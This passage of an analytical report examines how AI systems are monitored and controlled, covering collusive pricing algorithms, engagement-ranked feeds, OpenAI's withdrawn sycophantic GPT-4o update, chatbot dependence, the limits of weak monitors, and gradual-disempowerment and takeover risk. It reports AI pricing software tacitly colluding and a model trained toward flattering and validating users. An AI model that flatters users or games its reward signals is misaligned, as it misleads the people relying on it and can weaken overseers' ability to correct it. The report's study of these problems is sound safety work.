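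The evidence for platform rules therefore comes from theory and simulation, and the simulations used the same kind of program that critics consider unrealistic. Under these rules, buyers see fewer products, and sellers may cut quality to stay cheapest. A marketplace that takes a share of each sale may not want low prices. *Institutional AI* mentions work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit weaknesses in AI shopping assistants. The rules also depend on a platform directing buyers to sellers, and nobody directs drivers to petrol stations that way.

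### The five questions for pricing algorithms

The harm is the gap between the actual price and a competitive price that nobody can observe. The more promising controllers both rely on other measurements. A limit on data is enforced by checking what goes into the software, and a platform rule by checking which sellers have cut their prices, which is easy to see and hard to fake.

The platform can respond to a price cut at once, while courts, legislatures and researchers take years. German stations could buy pricing software starting in 2017, but the first version of the petrol study did not appear until 2020. Buyers who overpaid in the meantime are unlikely to get their money back, whereas an exchange can cancel faulty trades the same day.

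Both controllers use a model that people worked out at design time, the economic theory of why sellers keep prices high. At run time, the platform only has to compare prices and remember recent ones. If such rules work in real markets, they will support the weakest of the four conclusions about what a controller needs. An authority that tests programs in a simulated industry needs narrow competence.

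Sellers' pricing programs adapt to whatever rule they face without anyone deciding that they should, for example by taking turns at being the cheapest. Designers therefore have to test a platform rule against programs that keep learning. Companies that sell pricing tools may respond to limits on data by relying on public prices, which were enough for collusion in the experiments.

There is more evidence of the harm than of the remedies' effects. Simulated sellers have kept prices high in many experiments, and the German margins suggest that real sellers sometimes do too. The platform rules have lowered prices in simulation, but no comparison yet shows how either remedy affects the prices people pay.

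## Recommendation feeds and chat assistants: effects on people and groups

Feeds and chat assistants may change how people feel, what they believe and how they treat each other. These effects are much harder to measure than the money buyers lose to collusive prices. The companies that run feeds and assistants rely heavily on what users do in the moment, such as commenting on a post or pressing a thumbs-up button.

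### How a feed ranks posts

A recommendation feed is the list of posts or videos that a platform such as Facebook or YouTube picks for each user. The platform may want advertising revenue, satisfied users and perhaps a healthy public debate. These goals don't help a program decide which post to show a user now, because nobody can trace how a single post affects whether that person still uses the platform next year.

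According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, platforms therefore use engagement, a score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. A typical feed works in four steps:

1. A fast program narrows the available posts to a few hundred.
2. A slower one predicts how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each of these, mainly from what similar users did with similar posts.
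3. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It puts the highest scores first, then makes adjustments, for example so that one person's posts don't fill the feed.

The third step is

score = total of (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action).

Twitter published part of its code in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that, if a note in that code is accurate, a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered as 75.

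Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. Counting only these two actions, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 27 = 0.185. An insulting post about a politician has a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 27 = 1.09, almost six times as much. The formula has no term for insults and gives a furious reply the same weight as a friendly one.

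X (formerly Twitter) still ranks posts by predicted engagement in the code released in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A neural network with the design of a language model now makes the predictions.

The ranking program is the agent in this case, and the company controls it in two main ways. The company chooses the program's weights and judges the result by totals such as time spent, comments and daily users. It can also demote posts that another program has flagged, for example as likely hate speech, so that fewer people see them.

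The effect of demotion is hard to predict. In a simplified simulation by the Knight First Amendment Institute, making a post 10% less visible hardly changed how many people it reached, while making it 20% less visible cut its reach to about a tenth. A likely reason is that a post keeps spreading only while

new viewers per viewer × share of visibility left > 1.

If every 100 viewers of a post normally lead to 120 more, a demotion that cuts that number by 10% leaves 108, and the post still spreads. A 20% cut leaves 96, so each round of viewers is smaller than the last. A company that tried only the 10% cut might wrongly conclude that demotion doesn't work.

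### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses. According to Fortune (2018), he changed his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Axios' *Media Trends* noted that the company would stop measuring success by time spent and look at engagement such as comments.

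Facebook's head of News Feed warned that publishers whose posts drew few reactions or comments could expect the largest losses, in a post quoted in Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it “good for people”* (2018). Publishers could infer from this that posts that drew more reactions and comments would protect them.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe what followed. They found that Facebook had also acted because comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017 and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

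Facebook measured success with points. A like was worth one point, a reshare without text or a reaction such as an angry face was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

A BuzzFeed post listing things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying drew 16,000 comments, many from people who criticized BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. If just a tenth of the comments counted as significant, at 30 points each, they earned the post 48,000 points before multipliers, the same as 48,000 likes. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, while articles about animals and self-care had trouble reaching people.

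By the company's own measures, the change worked. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had expected, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer thought their feeds had become worse. Its researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

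Political parties adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. This is another example of Goodhart's law. Comments may have been a fair sign of meaningful contact until publishers and parties began writing posts to attract them.

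BuzzFeed and the parties had reasons to blame Facebook, since many of them had lost readers through the change. Nobody compared the Polish party with a similar one under the old ranking. But Facebook's own data scientists reached much the same conclusion, which is stronger evidence.

Their proposed remedies included reducing the boost that the ranking gave to posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. Early tests suggested that doing this for civic and health topics limited false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the score that had caused the trouble.

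BNN Bloomberg's *Facebook hobbled team tasked with stemming harmful content* reports that staff proposals to change the ranking were often blocked or overruled. Facebook disputed the wider charge. One spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed, and another cited outside research as evidence that Facebook was not a significant driver of polarization. In August 2021 the company expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

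### Experiments on the size of the harm

Internal documents can show what a formula rewarded, but not how much it changed the people who read the feed. Researchers have tried to measure that effect with experiments, but the results seem to conflict.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a few weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users reported slightly better well-being and had less polarized views on policy than people who kept using Facebook, but knew less about the news. Deactivation removes friends' photos and local groups along with the feed's ranking, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the harm.

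Academics working with Facebook's owner, Meta, ran experiments around the 2020 American election and published the first results in 2023. In one, they gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users spent less time on the platform and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Removing reshared posts, or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, also had little effect on polarization. Meta was taking emergency measures against misinformation at the time, so the comparison group didn't have the usual feed.

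Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a more targeted change, which did have an effect. They used a browser extension to re-rank volunteers' feeds on X without the company's help. The extension raised or lowered posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy. People who saw fewer of these posts felt slightly warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt slightly colder. A chronological feed can contain plenty of hostile posts, which may be why switching to one did so little in 2020.

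Gauthier and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation. In their experiment on X, switching people from a chronological feed to the ranked one made some of their political opinions more conservative, but switching others from ranked to chronological did not have the opposite effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, mainly those of conservative activists, and they kept following these accounts afterwards. If Facebook's ranking had similar lasting effects, an experiment that turned it off in 2020 would have come too late to detect them. But the two platforms differ in many ways, and neither switch on X had a clear effect on how people felt about the other party.

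All these experiments changed the feeds of a tiny share of users, so they could not detect effects that come from posters changing what they write. The Polish party would not have become more positive because a few thousand people had a different feed, so both groups in an experiment would have read the same negative posts. Friends in different groups also influence each other. Feeds could therefore have a larger effect on public debate even if the experiments find little or no effect on individuals, but the experiments don't show that they do.

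Platforms could also rank posts by what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm selected for them. Ranking by their stated preferences reduced angry and partisan posts, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with, which is a different social harm.

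### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a chat assistant writes its own responses, so much of the control over an assistant takes place in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its models write responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

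On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its assistant ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

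Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the honest answer wins:

honest: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4
flattering: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6.

With equal weights, the honest answer scores 6.5 and the flattering one 7.5, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

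OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. That test was hardly independent of the training, which had just rewarded the model for getting good ratings. The tuna commission was better protected against an error in its catch rates because its genetic data came from a different source.

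OpenAI's expert testers also tried the model. None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. It weighed the testers' vague unease against the good figures and released the update.

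The problem became clear after two days of real use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good.

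The episode supports part of the argument for an intelligent controller, since people noticed something that no fixed measure had detected. But they noticed it only vaguely, and the remedy was partly another fixed test. People may be needed mainly to discover new kinds of failure, which simpler checks can then test for, though such checks cover only failures that someone has already thought of.

### Studies of dependence on chatbots

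The sycophantic update was in use for only a few days. Dependence on an assistant could take months to develop, and a model that everyone considers well behaved might still cause it.

In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week study that randomly assigned about a thousand chatbot users to different ways of communicating with the chatbot, such as text or voice, and to different kinds of conversation. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, report that the updated version of the study found no significant effect of these assignments on the outcomes it measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more.

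A later experiment by Ibrahim and others changed the assistant's behaviour. According to Li and colleagues' summary, it found that three weeks of repeated interaction with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. The finding applies only to the response styles and population studied. Other researchers found that using AI companions briefly reduced loneliness, and did so repeatedly over a week. The two results are compatible, because something that relieves loneliness in the short term could still make other people seem like more effort later.

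In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and collected 575,000 about harms from AI. About 8,500 of these expressed grief because a company had changed or discontinued an AI companion. The grief posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the restored model for good.

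The posts don't show how common such grief is. Reddit users are younger and more often male than the general population, and more than half of these posts came from three forums about chatbots. A manual check found that about 30% of the posts the language model selected as harms were not harms. Still, the peaks are informative because they coincide with known events and became visible within days.

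Users' attachment to a model also makes its harms harder to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI could withdraw a four-day-old update with little harm to users. Withdrawing a model that people have confided in for a year may hurt them, even if their attachment to it was harmful. The longer a company takes to detect dependence, the more harm correcting it may do.

### Harms that build up over many conversations

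Li and colleagues compare such risks with those of social media. Their example is a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who reads any one of them will find nothing wrong. But over many conversations, the assistant keeps confirming the same view and learns which explanations the person accepts.

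They give three reasons why people overlook this kind of risk:

- **Salience.** A catastrophe is easy to imagine, and someone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer. A gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgment leaves no such record.
- **Attribution.** A person who becomes isolated while using an assistant may have turned to it because of the isolation, and both may be true at once.
- **Measurement.** Researchers have to choose an outcome, a period and a starting point, and an average can hide the people who are harmed. If 90 users feel one point better and ten feel nine points worse, the average change is zero.

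Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with social media has limits. They suggest that an assistant may form a tighter loop with its user than a feed does, because it can write a new answer to each objection, interpret what the person says about themselves, remember it and use it in other areas of life. This is a hypothesis about design, and nobody has shown that the effects are larger. They also don't claim that long use is harmful in itself, since repetition can help people learn or get support.

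Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the developer is much better placed than the user to notice gradual harm, such as a growing dependence on the assistant or delusions that become firmer as the assistant confirms them. A user who reads their own conversation one exchange at a time is unlikely to notice a change over months, but the developer may see it in data from many users.

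Lange argues from this difference that developers have a fiduciary duty to people who rely on an assistant over a long period. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. In his view, a developer that could detect a pattern of harm but doesn't look for it has failed in this duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm. He wants developers to monitor for gradual change as well as acute crises, and to decide in advance how they will respond. Outsiders with no commercial tie to the developer would review any claim that monitoring is too expensive.

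Li and colleagues would draw weaker conclusions from such data. A record of conversations may show that the assistant agreed with someone 200 times, but not what the person's friends said or what else happened that month. To learn whether the assistant caused harm, researchers need information about people's lives and a suitable comparison, for example between groups whose assistants have different memory settings. Aggregate monitoring is therefore more useful for finding patterns worth studying than for proving harm.

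Lange concedes that a developer must monitor users more closely to detect what they can't, which gives it more power over them. Li and colleagues recommend getting consent, limiting storage and collecting as little data as possible, so that a safeguard against manipulation doesn't produce the profile a manipulator would want.

Lange also identifies a conflict of interest. If a developer earns more when people keep chatting, that interest can influence the training target itself, so reviewing single answers won't remove the influence. He limits his argument to AI assistants, but Zuckerberg's condition for changing the feed is a good example of the same conflict, where a company can have capable monitors and still not act on what they find.

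### The five questions for feeds and assistants

The controllers mainly measure what users do in the moment. Comments, ratings and time spent are easy to count, but each can rise while people become angrier or more dependent. Facebook's surveys came closer to measuring what mattered and did detect a problem, but the company gave more weight to engagement.

Feedback on engagement arrives within seconds, while changes in a person's friendships or a country's politics may take years. This is worse than a plain delay, because the program has adjusted to engagement millions of times before anyone sees the slower changes. The GPT-4o update was an exception because its flattery was so obvious that people noticed within days.

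Part of the model is in the run-time program, which predicts what each user will do. This gives a feed a narrow competence at predicting engagement, not harm. Facebook had no comparable model of how publishers and political parties would respond to its new ranking weights. A former employee told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had grown so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

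Publishers, parties and users all adapt, and an assistant adapts to its reward signals during training. Users may also come to rely on an assistant in ways that make it harder to correct later. Most of those who adapt are not trying to get around a limit, unlike the fishing crews who under-reported their catch.

Facebook's new ranking slowed the fall in comments, but the company's own researchers found that it encouraged outrage. Experiments with feeds have found small or no effects on individual attitudes, and they could not measure effects on what parties and publishers write. OpenAI reversed its sycophantic update within days. The longest trial described here that studied dependence on chatbots lasted four weeks, and nobody yet has a good estimate of how many people become dependent.

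## Why weak monitors miss delayed and diffuse harms

Colluding sellers and engagement-based feeds can do harm that nobody would find by checking a single price or post. Diffuse harm is spread across so many people or transactions that each share looks negligible. Delayed harm appears long after the action that caused it. A monitor much less capable than the AI it watches seems especially likely to miss both kinds. But simple methods can detect some of these harms, and even a very intelligent monitor would miss others.

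### Losses below the threshold

Suppose a payment company flags every transaction in which a customer loses more than 10 euros, and pricing software overcharges 500 million transactions by 0.20 euros each. The monitor passes all of them, and customers lose

500,000,000 × 0.20 = 100,000,000 euros.

Lowering the threshold hardly helps, because honest prices also vary. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 euro, 42% of honest transactions are at least 0.20 euros above the average honest price, compared with 50% of overcharged ones. A threshold of 0.20 euros would produce hundreds of millions of flags that are almost useless for identifying who overcharged.

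A program that calculates averages is no more intelligent than one that checks a threshold, but it works much better because the ordinary variation largely cancels out. The average of 10,000 independent transactions typically misses the true figure by 1 ÷ √10,000 = 0.01 euros, so an overcharge of 0.20 euros is twenty times the typical error.

However, someone has to know what the average would have been without the overcharge. Competitors' prices provide a comparison if only one shop overcharges, but not if all the sellers collude, because their average already includes the overcharge.

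### Late feedback and timid correction

A late thermostat lets the temperature swing too far. Delay also limits how strongly a controller can correct an error. Let x(t) be the distance from the target at step t, and suppose that at each step the controller removes a fraction k of the latest distance it knows about, which is d steps old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k × x(t − d).

The error dies out only if k is between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)).

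| Delay in steps | Errors die out only if k is below | Largest k that never overshoots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 |

A controller with k = 1 removes the whole error in one step when there is no delay, but never settles when there is a delay of one step. If something pushes the system 10 points off target, the errors under that delay run 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, and then repeat.

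A controller that gets late feedback has to correct slowly, because it keeps responding to an error after it has already fixed it. For example, a platform might find that its feed is 10 points too hostile on some scale, using weekly surveys that take five weeks to process. If it removes half the reported excess each week, it makes six 5-point corrections before a survey shows the effect of the first. These total 30 points, so the feed goes from 10 points above the target to 20 below, and the later swings are even larger. The platform can avoid this by making small corrections, or by making one and waiting for the result, but the harm then lasts longer.

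Harm that grows by itself is harder to control. If the error grows by a fraction g per step when uncorrected, no value of k can control it once g reaches 1/d. With a delay of five steps, that limit is 20% growth per step.

These limits apply to a controller that reacts only to old readings. The insulin pump partly avoids them by counting insulin that is still working, so it doesn't correct the same high reading twice. A platform could also track changes that its surveys don't yet reflect. The model for this can be simple, but the platform has to know how strong each change's effect will be.

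The delay is even longer when the correction requires a new law or standard. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI, quotes her warning that safety standards can take years to develop or change.

### What a simple average can detect

Detecting a small harm doesn't take much intelligence if each person's outcome depends only on how the AI treats that person. Researchers can randomly assign people to use a product or not, and compare the averages of the two groups. The number of people they need is

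people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²,

where the effect is in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, this comes to 15.68 ÷ 0.0004 = 39,200 people per group.

An effect of this size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, which no therapist would notice in a patient. It could still matter across 500 million users. If distress follows a bell curve and people more than two standard deviations above the average need treatment, a shift of 0.02 standard deviations would raise their share from 2.28% to 2.39%, or about 550,000 more people.

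In this case, a program that compares two averages does better than an intelligent overseer who reads conversations one by one. The harm is an example of what Weaver called disorganized complexity, like the deaths a life insurer expects among its policyholders.

### When the comparison fails

The method stops working when people affect one another, which statisticians call interference. The feed experiments had this problem because both groups read the same posts. Suppose a new ranking does harm only by changing what people post, and every user, whichever ranking they have, is harmed by 0.02 standard deviations times the share of users who have the new ranking. If half have it, both groups are harmed by 0.01 standard deviations, and the experiment would find no difference even with millions more participants.

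Researchers can instead assign whole communities to one ranking or the other. But neighbours tend to resemble each other, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand strangers. The requirement becomes

communities per group = 39,200 × (1 + (m − 1) × r) ÷ m,

where m is the number of people in each community and r is the share of the variation that lies between communities. If r is 1%, researchers need 431 communities of 1,000 people in each group. Larger communities reduce this number only slightly, and it never falls below 392. The world has about 200 countries, so if the harm spreads throughout each country, even an experiment on the whole world would be too small to detect it reliably.

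The comparison also fails when nearly everybody uses an assistant, because the few who don't are probably unusual in other ways. Researchers can instead compare people now with people ten years ago, but an epidemic or a recession in between may have caused some of the difference.

Sometimes nobody has chosen the right outcome to measure. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew did not track flattery. Testing 1,000 outcomes at once, with a 5% risk of any false alarm, takes about 120,000 people per group, only three times as many as testing one. But someone still has to think of each outcome and start recording it in time.

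Finally, the result may come too late. If dependence on an assistant takes two years to develop and the company replaces its model every six months, the study will describe a model that nobody uses any more. Some damage also outlasts its cause. A local newspaper that closed because a feed stopped showing its articles probably won't reopen when the ranking changes.

### What a more intelligent monitor would add

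*Engineering a Safer World* says a controller must sense, understand, decide and act. More intelligence mainly improves understanding and deciding. A monitor that understood people well might have suggested testing for flattery before anyone complained. It could also look for accidental experiments, such as an outage that cuts off one region for a month, or predict a slow harm from its early causes.

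No monitor can distinguish two situations that produce the same records, such as identical prices that come from collusion in one market and high costs in another. An intelligent monitor might suggest forcing a price cut to tell them apart, but it would need the authority to order one. A simple program with that authority could run the same test.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a similar point about supervision in general, using results from control theory to argue that control requires a known system and sufficient feedback. People who review an AI's past actions also need a way to detect failures, and auditing its logs is useful only if the auditors can tell from them what happened.

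A more intelligent monitor therefore helps most when the data exist but nobody has thought to look at the right outcome. It may help with slow harms if its predictions are good, though people would have to act on those predictions before they could check them. It helps least when a harm spreads through a whole society at once, because nobody can observe what that society would have been like without the AI. Even a brilliant monitor would have to guess this from theory. Its guess might be better than a committee's, but there would be no proper way to test either one.

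### What incident records leave out

News reports are the main public record of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD collect them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that such databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few chronic or diffuse harms. A rising count may also mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or just that journalists have become more interested in it.

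To tell these explanations apart, they estimate harm and exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) independently. In one example, exposure is the number of conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm is the number of those conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
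|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

By these estimates, the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of such conversations rose because far more people used chatbots. The database entries are not a count of cases, since some describe many people at once, and most of the estimated conversations probably did not lead to an injury. Still, a regulator who looked only at the entries would have little idea of the scale.

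The estimates are rough. They start from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and from the company's own ratings of its models' responses. Mengesha and colleagues assume that other companies' chatbots have similar users and respond in similar ways. When they allow for uncertainty, they give only a 59% probability to the conclusion that use was growing while each conversation became safer. But they could hardly have made an estimate without OpenAI's figures, however well they reasoned.

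Company reports are another possible source. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved disclosed before and after each one. They counted an incident as disclosed if a filing mentioned the same type of risk, even in general terms.

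By this lenient standard, half the incidents never appeared. The share was 33% for system failures, such as errors and security breaches, and 98% (165 of 169) for "social system harms", which include disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Two incidents from November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, show the difference. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings already mentioned. Changes to Google's search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and the filings mentioned no risk of that kind.

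Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to whether anyone can make a company pay for the harm. Someone whose privacy a company violates can complain or claim compensation, so the harm may cost the company money and concern its investors. A weaker press harms the public but rarely gives any one person a claim. They can't confirm this explanation, because they observed what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost those companies.

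Disclosure has improved much less for social system harms than for other harms. The share of all incidents that never appeared fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that harm groups or society, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then. For social system harms, it fell only from 99% to 96%.

A company that omits these harms from its filings hasn't necessarily broken the law, since the filings exist to protect investors. Journalists had already noticed the incidents in the study, so some harms are left out because the company has no financial reason to record them, even though people know about them. The most diffuse harms may never become news, and the study could not count those.

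### Whether small losses could add up to catastrophe

Some researchers think such losses could eventually threaten humanity. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

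Her example is set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack that uses AI then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too divided to organize a recovery together. No single AI system causes the catastrophe, and people now treat many of the earlier harms as ordinary social problems.

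Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that today's world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects. She answers that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies for different sectors that share data and look for warning signs. She explains why monitoring would be valuable but doesn't show that it would work, and she leaves open which signs would reveal that a society is close to a critical threshold.

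*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence gradually, without a final shock. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy and can protest, and partly because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

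If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, companies and states that keep humans in charge may lose out to those that don't. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each AI may do exactly what its owner asks throughout, so a monitor that checked the systems one at a time would find nothing wrong. The economy might grow quickly and people might become richer even as they lost influence over what it produced.

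Fixing one part of the problem may make another part worse, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy what they need, but they depend on the government for money, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. A controller that measured only household income would count the policy as a success and miss this change.

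They suggest measuring human influence more directly, for example through AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions made by AI, or how complex laws have become. They admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point to show how well they serve people.

With a good index of human influence, a slow, steady decline would be detectable despite the delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the index fell by one point a year and each reading had a random error of about three points. About ten yearly readings would give an 80% chance of detecting the decline, and people would have lost about ten points by then. That might be early enough to respond. But nobody has such an index yet, and the decline could speed up if losses in one area caused losses in others.

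*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that because no single agent or event causes gradual loss of control, much of the risk management has to happen in society, by managing how AI is introduced and making sure that people's needs are met.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that worsens the decline. He thinks they treat people as onlookers, although new technology has often provoked organized resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. He also expects the effects to differ between countries. For example, the European Union's worker protections may soften job losses, and China's government can restrict how companies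 use AI.

The objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and the same everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect that people would stop it. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate some resistance, but they think companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and states could use AI to predict and suppress protest.

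Public resistance is a kind of controller that depends on feedback. People notice a lost job much sooner than a slow decline in how much their votes matter. If they react late and strongly, the delay equation suggests large swings instead of a steady decline. Jedlička similarly thinks the path of AI may branch or reverse suddenly.

Nobody has measured the overall trend, so an accumulative catastrophe remains a hypothesis. The lack of recorded harm is only weak evidence against it, because current records would miss much of that harm. The gaps in the records aren't evidence for it either.

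### Remedies and the harms they reach

Staged release means giving a new system to a small share of users first. If a company chooses the first 1% of 500 million users at random, it has 5 million people to compare with the rest, far more than it needs to detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. If it finds harm, it can stop the release before the harm reaches most users. But a two-week stage can't reveal a harm that takes a year to develop, and it provides little evidence about what happens once everyone uses the system. Longer stages would help detect slow harms but delay the benefits.

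A held-out group, in which randomly chosen people go without the new system for several years, is better at detecting delayed harm. A group of 39,200 would be fewer than one in 12,000 of those users, so the company would lose little. Keeping the group away from similar systems is harder, because its members may use a competitor's product instead. If half of them did, and that product had the same effect, the measured difference would be half as large and the company would need four times as many people to detect it. A held-out group also can't detect harm that reaches everyone through other people's behaviour. Detecting that harm would require whole communities to go without a useful product for years, which is harder to justify.

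Population surveys include people who have never used the system, so they can record harm that spreads from one person to another. Two surveys of 39,200 people each could detect a change of 0.02 standard deviations between one year and the next. Two surveys of 1,000 people each could reliably detect only a change about six times as large. Even with large surveys, a slight shift in who agrees to answer could easily produce a difference of 0.02, and the results don't show what caused a change. Surveys are much more useful if they start early, since nobody can go back and survey people as they were before AI became common.

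Incident reporting works better for sudden harms and for discovering kinds of failure that nobody expected. Current reporting duties are narrow. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to the authorities but not to the public. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers and mainly the most extreme events. Even much broader duties would do little about a harm that no single user can recognize. For harms too diffuse or too private to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

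Those companies may have little reason to collect such data if the results could embarrass them. Public disclosure can change behaviour, and Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. For harms that give no individual a claim, they suggest that public authorities impose fines, so that investors care about the cost. The European Commission can already fine very large online platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover. An authority would still have to show that the company caused the harm, and for that it would need the comparison groups and early surveys that are missing today.

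## What separates the controllers that worked from those that failed

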